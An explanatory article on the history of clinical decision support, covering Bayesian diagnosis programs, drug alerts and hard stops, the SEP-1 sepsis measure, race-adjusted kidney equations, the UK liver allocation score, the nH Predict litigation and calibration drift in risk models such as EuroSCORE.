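Different frequencies can change the answer for the same patient. In this example, a patient's pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, and the patient has rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor's hand lifts off). The only candidate diagnoses are appendicitis and non-specific pain. The starting shares below come from British surgical admissions reported in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006). The symptom frequencies are invented.

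| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share, both hospitals | 34% | 66% |
| **Hospital A:** pain has moved | 60% | 20% |
| Rebound tenderness | 70% | 25% |
| Product of the three | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Probability | **81%** | 19% |
| **Hospital B:** pain has moved | 45% | 40% |
| Rebound tenderness | 80% | 60% |
| Product of the three | 0.122 | 0.158 |
| Probability | 44% | **56%** |

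The same patient's leading diagnosis is appendicitis with hospital A's frequencies and non-specific pain with hospital B's. Doctors at hospital B may record rebound tenderness more readily, which would make it weaker evidence there.

The starting shares also affect the result. In a worldwide sample that Liu and colleagues reproduce, appendicitis accounts for 45% of patients with one of these two conditions. With that figure in hospital B's calculation, appendicitis is again the more likely diagnosis, at 55%.

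In *Geographical variation in disease presentation* (1981), de Dombal and two colleagues examined international records, including those of 6,000 patients with acute abdominal pain. The share of each disease and the frequency of symptoms varied so much between places that the three saw a "considerable potential threat" to the widespread use of any automated system. According to Hasman, such variation arises because doctors refer different kinds of patients to different hospitals and because doctors in different places interpret the same terms differently. He adds that using the program could become dangerous where the terms had a different meaning, and that clinicians needed training before it worked well in a new hospital.

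### The program away from home

Liu and colleagues collected the later tests. The table compares two of them with the original test at Leeds, for the diagnosis of appendicitis.

| Test of the Leeds program | Sensitivity: program | Sensitivity: doctors | Specificity: program | Specificity: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1972 | 98.8% | 87.4% | 95.9% | 85.1% |
| Kirkeby, 1987 | 72.2% | 77.8% | 52.5% | 39.0% |
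| Wellwood, 1992 | 63.1% | 79.2% | 94.7% | 92.0% |

Kirkeby's test included only 18 patients with appendicitis, so its sensitivity estimates are very uncertain. Wellwood's included 130, of whom the program missed 48 and the doctors missed 27.

The pattern extended beyond Leeds. Liu and colleagues compared 30 studies of decision tools for abdominal pain, several of which tested the same tool. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high when tools were tested at the centre that built them as when they were tested elsewhere (95% confidence interval 3 to 22). Some of that gap may reflect who did the testing rather than differences between patients. Developers ran all the same-centre tests, and the ratio was about three times as high when developers tested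 their own tools as when others did.

Scottish results were no better. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayesian program and an amended version on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The original program's accuracy ranged from 48% to 59% across the hospitals and the amended version's from 56% to 62%, while clinicians were right in 65% of cases at all three. At its best hospital, the amended version trailed clinicians by only about three points.

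### Was it the computer or the form?

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), the largest study of the Leeds program, had reported a success three years earlier. It covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres, before and after the program was introduced. By then the program used data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

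The program itself was right in only 68.2% of the 5,739 cases with a recorded computer diagnosis and a known outcome, far below the 91.8% at Leeds in 1971. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that more junior doctors supplied the findings in their study, whereas registrars had done so in the original one. That is plausible, so differences between patients may not account for the whole loss of accuracy.

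The program had a 32% error rate, yet care improved substantially when doctors used it. Part of the improvement came from the structured form they had to fill in first, which had the same questions for every patient. At four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups with different combinations of form, computer and feedback on their past accuracy. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone and to 64.8% with the form and computer, so the form accounted for 11 of the 19 points. Some of the overall gain came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The share of patients with no recorded diagnosis fell from 14% before the study to 2% during it, and each omission counted as an error.

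An earlier episode at Leeds fits this explanation. As the first trial grew to 552 patients, the senior clinicians' own diagnoses improved markedly and the share of burst appendices fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figures moved back towards their old levels. The doctors seem to have worked differently while they filled in forms and somebody checked the results.

The computer may still have helped, since accuracy was eight points higher with it than with the form alone. But the evidence for an effect on patients is weak. Liu and colleagues found only one eligible randomised trial, Wellwood's, with 5,193 patients. Doctors with some form of decision support admitted 34.2% to 38.5% of patients, compared with 42.8% for those without, but rates of burst appendices and unnecessary operations did not differ significantly. Even the admissions result needs caution, because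 the trial's comparison group was probably treated earlier than the other groups. Whipps Cross Hospital in London contributed 5,194 patients to the 1986 study and admitted the same 42.8% of them before the program arrived.

In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review published the same year as his Scottish test, Sutton (1989) credited much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback, and urged researchers to work on those instead of the computer. Liu and colleagues later estimated that, under their assumptions, a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer program.

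### From answers to assistance

Hasman reports that the desktop version also took too long, at five minutes per patient for a clinician seeing 15 to 20 a day. Doctors rarely felt that they needed it either, because they trusted their own diagnoses. In a study he describes of a different program, for treating fractures, residents were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of those diagnoses were correct.

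De Dombal never wanted the program to replace the doctor. His team compared it to a stethoscope, whose evidence a clinician is free to disregard, and he argued that programs should make up for human weaknesses and leave human strengths alone. INTERNIST-1's developers also moved toward assisting doctors during the 1980s, when they reused its knowledge base in Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Doctors could use QMR to look up the findings in a disease or the possible causes of a finding, as well as to ask for a list of diagnoses.

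In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues published a comparison of QMR and three other commercial programs, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Ten expert clinicians supplied 105 difficult cases based on real patients. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the output in 52% to 71% of cases, and on average only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses listed were relevant. The programs missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts thought reasonable, but each added about two per case that the experts had not considered and accepted as relevant.

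A list like that is a poor answer, but it could be a useful prompt if the reader can tell the good suggestions from the bad. Berner and colleagues therefore recommended the programs only for physicians who could do so. They did not measure whether the extra suggestions changed anyone's treatment.

Hasman concluded that doctors would use such programs widely only if hospitals built them into the systems that already stored patients' records. The program could then take its data from the record and respond without a doctor having to ask, as alerts in hospital records later did.

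## 1990s to 2026: rules built into records, protocols and payment

Some hospitals had begun building decision support into patients' records by the time Hasman recommended it. Doctors ordered drugs on a screen instead of on paper, and the software compared each order with the patient's allergies, other drugs and laboratory results. Bates and colleagues (1998) found that serious medication errors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston fell by 55% after the hospital introduced computerised ordering.

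A rule built into the medical record is harder to ignore than de Dombal's program, which a surgeon who disagreed could disregard. It can also gradually become hard to change. First, programmers code the rule into the system, so it runs on every patient. The hospital then makes its answer the default or blocks the alternatives. Later, a regulator or insurer ties compliance to a quality score or a payment. By then several organisations depend on the rule, and often none of them has a duty to revise it. Not every rule goes through all these steps, and each step can be sensible on its own.

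### Alerts that doctors dismiss

In 2009 the US Congress offered hospitals and doctors money to adopt electronic records. To qualify, they had to switch on automatic checks for drug interactions and allergies, but they did not have to show that the warnings were useful.

Clinicians dismiss most of these warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of drug alerts. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, mostly by comparing the clinician's reason with guidelines and the patient's chart. Clinicians most often gave as their reason that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

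The share of overrides that are appropriate varies with the type of alert. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in American primary care. Doctors overrode 60% of them, and 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, but only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate.

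If those samples are representative, 1,000 interaction alerts lead to about 409 appropriate overrides and 191 inappropriate ones, while 1,000 kidney alerts lead to about 230 and 552. By the one-half rule for overrides, and counting all mistakes equally, doctors did better by overriding interaction alerts than they would have by obeying them all, but did worse by overriding kidney alerts. Still, doctors forced to obey every kidney alert would have followed the wrong instruction about 230 times.

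The usual explanation for the bad overrides is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss the important ones too. This fits the kidney study, where the 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who received fewer. But these 40 prescribers may also have had more patients with stable kidney disease, for whom a repeated warning added no new information.

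Many alerts can be irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen alerts that doctors often overrode. Other alerts work. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a randomised trial of warnings to pharmacists that linked drugs to laboratory results. Inappropriate dosing occurred in 33% of patient-drug combinations with the warnings and 49% without them. When override rates are high, it therefore makes sense to identify the alerts that doctors are right to override and remove only those.

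### Defaults and hard stops

A default setting changes what doctors prescribe without forbidding other choices. Delgado and colleagues (2018) studied two emergency departments whose new record system set the default opioid prescription to ten tablets. The share of prescriptions for exactly ten tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. Doctors could still enter a different number, so the default put patients with unusual needs at little disadvantage.

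A hard stop removes that freedom. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near hard stop in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect, which can cause serious bleeding. They randomised 1,981 clinicians at two academic hospitals either to an alert that made it very difficult to order the two drugs together or to usual practice. They counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

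The alert worked by that measure, as clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But the trial ended early because four patients had delayed treatment, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes the delays as clinically important and the patients as needing immediate treatment. It also found that almost all the alerts it covered improved prescribing.

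The trial measured orders, so it cannot show how many bleeds the alert prevented, and the balance of benefit and harm is unknown. It does show how a hard stop can harm a patient who needs the forbidden combination. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the standard treatment for a type of pneumonia that affects people with weakened immunity, and some of them take warfarin. The interaction is nearly always worth avoiding, but for these patients it may be less dangerous than going without the standard treatment.

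Hospital policy can have a similar effect even when the software doesn't block anything. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false positives. Policy required bedside staff to assess every one, which took nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that decisions remained with care teams.

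### A fluid volume tied to payment

In October 2015, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, introduced SEP-1, a measure that scores American hospitals on their treatment of sepsis. Hospitals must report how often they complete a bundle of steps on time, including a blood lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics. Patients with septic shock, very low blood pressure or a high lactate must also receive 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for someone weighing 70 kilograms.

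The measure is all-or-nothing, so a case fails if staff miss a single required step. The original version made no exception to the required fluid volume for patients with heart failure or kidney failure. A doctor who had good reasons to give such a patient only one litre therefore lowered the hospital's score.

CMS later added an exception that lets a clinician order less than the full volume if the record states the amount and a reason, such as heart failure, kidney failure or concern about fluid overload. The full volume is still the default, and someone will audit the clinician's reason for departing from it. The financial pressure has also increased. Hospitals were at first paid for reporting the measure, whatever their results, but from the 2026 fiscal year the results count in the programme that adjusts Medicare's payments to hospitals for quality.

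No published source connects the protocol in Henderson to SEP-1, but the exception is meant for patients like Hart's. The exception helps only if bedside staff know about it and the hospital's own protocol includes it. A charge nurse may be following an order set written before CMS changed the rule.

The full volume may not harm these patients on average. In a study of 1,032 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock, Kuttab and colleagues (2019) found that those who did not receive 30 millilitres per kilogram within three hours were more likely to die, whether or not they had conditions such as heart or kidney failure. But doctors chose who received less, and may have held back fluid from the patients who looked worst. The study is a reason not to withhold fluid from everyone with a kidney diagnosis, but it doesn't show what to do for a particular woman on dialysis.

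### What fixed protocols achieve

Protocols exist because clinicians forget things, notice sepsis late and vary in their practice for no good reason. The structured form at Leeds improved diagnosis partly by making every doctor ask the same questions. A sepsis protocol can improve treatment in the same way, by making care more consistent, and a busy emergency department at night may need it most.

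The best evidence comes from New York, which began requiring hospitals to adopt sepsis protocols and report their results in 2013, after a 12-year-old boy, Rory Staunton, died of sepsis that doctors had failed to recognise. Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared New York with four states that had no such mandate, using more than a million admissions. The hospital death rate fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After adjustment, New York's rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than the trend in the other states would have predicted. New York's death rate was higher to begin with and had more room to fall, so the mandate may not explain the whole difference.

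*Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) examined which parts of the New York protocols mattered. Among 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals, each hour's delay in giving antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death, while a delay in completing the initial fluids had no clear association with death. The findings are observational, but they suggest that the protocols' benefit came more from prompt recognition and antibiotics than from a fixed amount of fluid.

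The evidence for SEP-1 itself is weaker. Townsend and colleagues (2022) found that 21.8% of Medicare patients whose care met the measure died within 30 days, compared with 27.5% of matched patients whose care did not. Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups, and complicated patients are harder to treat on schedule. A systematic review by Ford and colleagues (2025) found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that introducing or complying with SEP-1 reduced deaths.

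Early goal-directed therapy was a more elaborate protocol. For six hours, staff adjusted fluids, drugs and transfusions to reach set targets for blood pressure, pressure in a central vein and the oxygen content of venous blood. In a 2001 trial of 263 patients at one Detroit hospital, the protocol reduced deaths in hospital from 46.5% to 30.5%. Three large randomised trials, ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe, later compared it with usual care, in which doctors decided for themselves.

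| Trial | Main location | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care | Measured at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS, 2014 | United States | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% | 60 days |
| ARISE, 2014 | Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% | 90 days |
| ProMISe, 2015 | England | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% | 90 days |

None of the differences was statistically significant. ProCESS also tested a simpler protocol that did not need a central venous catheter, and 18.2% of the patients in that group died.

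The trials undermine the idea that doctors must follow numerical targets for six hours after the early steps of sepsis care. Once those steps were complete, patients did as well when doctors used their own judgement as when they followed the targets. Most patients had already received antibiotics and roughly two litres of fluid before they were assigned to a group, and usual care had improved since 2001, partly because guidelines had encouraged doctors to act early. The results therefore still support a protocol, but one that is strict about recognising sepsis and starting antibiotics and looser about how much fluid follows.

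### Rules without an owner

Someone has to notice that a rule needs changing and have the authority to change it. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital that reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the gland. In 2009 the drug's internal code changed and nobody updated the alert, so it stopped appearing for patients who started the drug after that. Staff did not discover the fault until 2013. In a survey for the same paper, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said their systems had malfunctioned at least once.

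An organisation that profits from a rule has a reason not to change it. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a plan at the insurer CVS to require advance approval for fewer treatments. According to a March 2022 presentation, CVS "de-prioritized" the plan because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward".

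Assigning responsibility for a rule is even harder when it applies to a whole country. The University of Michigan's committee could switch off a sepsis alert on its own, but no single hospital could change the equation that laboratories nationwide used to estimate kidney function.

### The race term in kidney estimates

Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A higher level usually means less filtering. An equation published in 1999 multiplied the result by about 1.2 if the patient was Black, and its 2009 successor multiplied it by 1.159. In the research data, Black participants had, on average, better measured kidney function than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. The developers suggested, on thin evidence, that greater muscle mass was the reason.

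Near a threshold, the multiplier could change whether a patient qualified for care. In the United States, adults can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. If the 2009 equation gives 18 before the race term, a patient recorded as white qualifies, but a patient recorded as Black with identical results gets 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and cannot start accumulating time until their kidneys deteriorate further.

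The race term was printed in the equation, so nobody had to uncover it. Medical students and doctors campaigned against it, and some hospitals began dropping it on their own in 2017. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) listed it among a dozen or so race-adjusted tools. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race.

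Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed the replacement, found that the 2009 equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units. Without its race term, the same equation would have underestimated it by 7.1. The new creatinine equation shifts the error instead of removing it, underestimating Black participants' kidney function by 3.6 and overestimating everyone else's by 3.9. An underestimate can also do harm if it leads a doctor to withhold a drug. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the errors.

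The transplant system also corrected some past decisions, which few revisions of clinical algorithms have done. From January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old equations had delayed and to credit them with the lost waiting time. By early 2024 more than 14,000 patients had received credit, averaging about two years.

### The liver score and younger patients

Until 2018, a British transplant centre that received a donated liver largely chose which of its own patients would get it. NHS Blood and Transplant then introduced a national ranking, the Transplant Benefit Score. For each patient, one model predicts survival without a transplant and another predicts survival with the liver on offer. The score is the difference between the two, so it should favour the patients who would gain the most life. Simulations before the launch predicted fewer deaths on the waiting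 list.

The difficulty lies in the horizon, because the models count survival only up to five years. An invented example shows the effect.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival with a transplant | 35 years | 12 years |
| Expected survival without one | 3 years | 1 year |
| Full gain | 32 years | 11 years |
| Gain counted within five years | 2 years | 4 years |

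The younger patient gains nearly three times as much life but gets half the score. Almost all transplant recipients are likely to survive most of the five years, so the ranking depends heavily on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Younger patients tend to survive longer without one, which lowers their ranking.

The problem became widely known through patients and their doctors. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on a young woman's long wait, and Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the paper that patients under 45 could not score highly enough for priority, however ill they were. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced the disadvantage to the five-year limit in *Does the UK's Liver Transplant Matching Algorithm Systematically Exclude Younger Patients?*

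A short horizon is defensible because predictions for 20 years ahead are much less reliable and a longer horizon would push older patients down the list. But choosing a horizon means choosing whom to favour, and more accurate predictions within the five years would not settle that choice. The score was still in use when Narayanan and colleagues wrote, more than a year after the newspaper's report. Replacing it means reordering a national list, where helping one group makes another wait longer.

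### nH Predict and the length of a stay

The dispute over nH Predict is about whether its estimates became rules. The tool compares a patient with a database of earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth, whose plans had used naviHealth since July 2019, bought the company in 2020.

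Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to refuse care. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's coverage ended and that he appealed, but denies the allegations about the algorithm.

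The widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, if 10,000 patients are refused, 20 appeal and 18 win, while the other 9,980 cases remain unexamined. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far below 90%, but such a high reversal rate is still concerning. A reversal also does not prove that the algorithm caused the denial.

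UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. According to the company, only physicians refuse care, after reviewing the individual patient and without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether a stay is still necessary. They stopped using it to approve care in advance in May 2023, two months after the news site STAT published an investigation.

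Even on this account, the estimate can influence when somebody questions a patient's stay, and it would have more influence if staff had to match it. Potter cites STAT's reporting on internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, with possible discipline for employees who missed it. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which leaves almost no room for a patient who heals slowly. If the reporting is accurate, requiring a physician to sign each refusal would not have made the process flexible, because staff were already under pressure to match the estimate before a case reached the physician.

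The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for advance approval of care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. The figures do not isolate the effect of nH Predict, because the company was introducing several kinds of automation at the time and the pandemic disrupted normal practice. The investigators called the data troubling regardless of whether software or people had made the decisions.

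CMS tightened its rules for these plans from 2024. It told insurers they could use an algorithm to help make a decision, but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage.

By autumn 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025, the judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's development, use and oversight, but left the tool's role in coverage decisions for later (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). A schedule set in May gave a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the request to certify a class of patients, and the case was expected to be ready for trial in December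 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may move, because on 1 September the judge extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky, where the plaintiffs call the tool's predictions "rigid and unrealistic", according to Open Minds' *Class-Action Lawsuit Accuses Humana Of Using AI Algorithms*. MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025) reports that a judge allowed the case to proceed in August 2025.

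The Minnesota case may never show how accurate the predictions were. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and under the March order the company does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code.

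## 2000 to 2025: how risk scores go out of date

A clinical rule can also get worse even if nobody changes it, because medicine changes around it. A risk score reflects how patients' features related to their outcomes when its developers collected their data. If surgery later becomes safer, the score keeps predicting deaths at the old rate. This movement of predicted risks away from observed frequencies over time is called calibration drift. The score may still rank patients well, so a hospital that checks only the AUROC can miss the problem.

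### EuroSCORE and safer heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery from facts such as age, a recent heart attack and the type of operation. Surgeons use it when deciding whether to operate, and health services use it to compare hospitals whose patients differ. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, the first version dates from 1999 and drew on 14,781 patients in eight European countries. It added up points, a method that tended to underestimate the danger for high-risk patients. A 2003 version therefore used the same data with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

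*Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* followed the logistic version through 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Share of operations that were only a coronary bypass | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |

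The score already predicted too many deaths in 2001, and by 2011 actual deaths were only 37% of the number predicted. Predictions rose because patients were older and fewer had a simple bypass, while deaths fell because care improved. The two trends may be connected, since better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

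An error of this size can hide poor care. In 2011, a hospital with average patients could have had a death rate of 5.6%, twice the national figure, and still have had about a quarter fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted. The error can also mislead individual patients. In *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a national series covering 2002 to 2016, the death rate among patients aged 80 and over fell from 8.9% to 4.4%, while their average score rose from 14.2% to 15.0%. A surgeon who quoted the score to these patients in 2016 would have overstated their risk more than threefold on average.

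EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2012. Its developers built it from data on more than 22,000 patients who had surgery in 43 countries during 12 weeks of 2010. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) found that it consistently overestimated deaths for every type of major heart operation in the Netherlands. Mastroiacovo, Bonomi and colleagues (2023), in *Is EuroSCORE II still a reliable predictor for cardiac surgery mortality*, tested it on 4,034 patients in Milan between 2016 and 2022. It ranked patients by risk well (AUROC 0.83), but it overestimated deaths in planned operations with the lowest scores and greatly underestimated them in urgent operations with scores above 10%. The mix of operations had also changed, as bypass-only operations made up 46.7% of the development sample but 16.7% of the Milan patients.

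Risk scores can also predict too few deaths. At a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level, 7.9% of 1,486 patients died in hospital between 2019 and early 2026, compared with a predicted 3.1%, according to *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*. The gap showed no significant trend over those years, which suggests a lasting difference between this centre and the hospitals in the development sample rather than drift.

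### Seven models in veterans' hospitals

EuroSCORE is a regression, so its history doesn't show whether other kinds of model last longer. Davis and colleagues (2017) studied this question in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) during a hospital stay. Some were regressions, and the others included a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The researchers then tested each model, unchanged, on admissions from each of the next nine years.

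All seven models kept their discrimination, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but increasingly overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over the years in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Prevalence shift explains part of the overprediction, which was strongly linked to a fall in the rate of kidney injury from 7.7% to 6.2%. The differences between models coincided with concept shift.

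Davis's 2017 thesis on the same hospitals, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, added models of death within 30 days of admission. For this outcome, the random forest and neural network were again less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients, but so was a regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small. She concluded that regressions generally need more frequent checks and updates than machine learning models.

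*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions that found the opposite. Logistic regression stayed well calibrated in later periods, while random forests and another tree-based method made predictions that were too extreme. A model's type is therefore a poor guide to how long it will stay accurate, so a hospital has to check the one it uses.

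### Sepsis models at one Boston hospital

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), Guo, Pfohl and colleagues trained neural networks on intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to predict four outcomes, using data available four hours after admission. Models trained on records from 2008–2010 and tested on later years lost more accuracy for sepsis and long stays than for death or the need for a ventilator. The largest loss was for sepsis, where the AUROC fell by 0.09. They also expressed a fall in AUROC as a number of patients, which is more meaningful to a nurse answering alerts.

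The table applies the sepsis results to 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%.

| Training data | Test data | Missed cases, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The old model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than clinicians would have expected from its original test. Staff would struggle to notice such a small change from day to day. Adding training data up to 2016 eliminated the extra missed case and some of the extra false alarms. Guo and colleagues also tried techniques that look for relationships that hold in every period, hoping they would continue to hold. None did substantially better than ordinary training on the same years.

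*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from MIT and the news site STAT used records from the same hospital to look for causes. The team wanted to study the sepsis models of Epic and of Dascena, a smaller company, but neither model is public. They built their own versions from the kinds of data each company's model uses, so the results do not measure the commercial products. The Dascena version used age and six vital signs. The Epic version added laboratory results, drugs, chronic diagnoses and other entries. The team trained both versions on records from 2008–2010 and measured their AUROC in later years.

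| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic-type data, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnostic codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic-type data, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnostic codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Vital signs and age, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

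The neural network with Epic-type data ended up barely better than guessing. In October 2015 the hospital had switched to a new edition of the diagnostic codes, which the model could not use because it had been trained only on the old one. When the team retrained it without any codes, most of the loss in performance disappeared. In models trained and tested on all the years together, including the codes raised the AUROC only from 0.783 to 0.787.

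Yang and colleagues call the coding change a major cause of the decline in the models with Epic-type data. That explanation fits the neural network but not the logistic regression, which lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. By 2017–2019, doctors were also taking fewer samples for bacterial culture in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis had moved from 9 hours to 12. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so a change in ordering habits can move the recorded onset even if patients fall ill as before.

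Clinicians told the team that hospital acquisitions and partnerships could have changed the patients and these habits. In *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, Halamka and Cerrato go further, writing that an influx of suburban patients had a major impact and naming the 2019 acquisition of Lahey Health. But the data end in 2019, and the neural network's performance had already collapsed by 2016. The evidence for mergers comes from interviews, not from an experiment like the one that tested the coding change.

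Halamka and Cerrato also quote Nigam Shah of Stanford University, a co-author of the Guo study, who suggested that models come with a recommended retraining interval. A schedule suits gradual drift like EuroSCORE's but would work less well for a change that happens in a single day, as the new codes did. Davis and colleagues recommend responding to periods of rapid drift as well as updating on a schedule.

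### Recalibration

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and corrects its output. Statisticians first convert each predicted risk p to a logit, the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

They then use recent patients to estimate two numbers, a and b, and calculate a corrected risk p′:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

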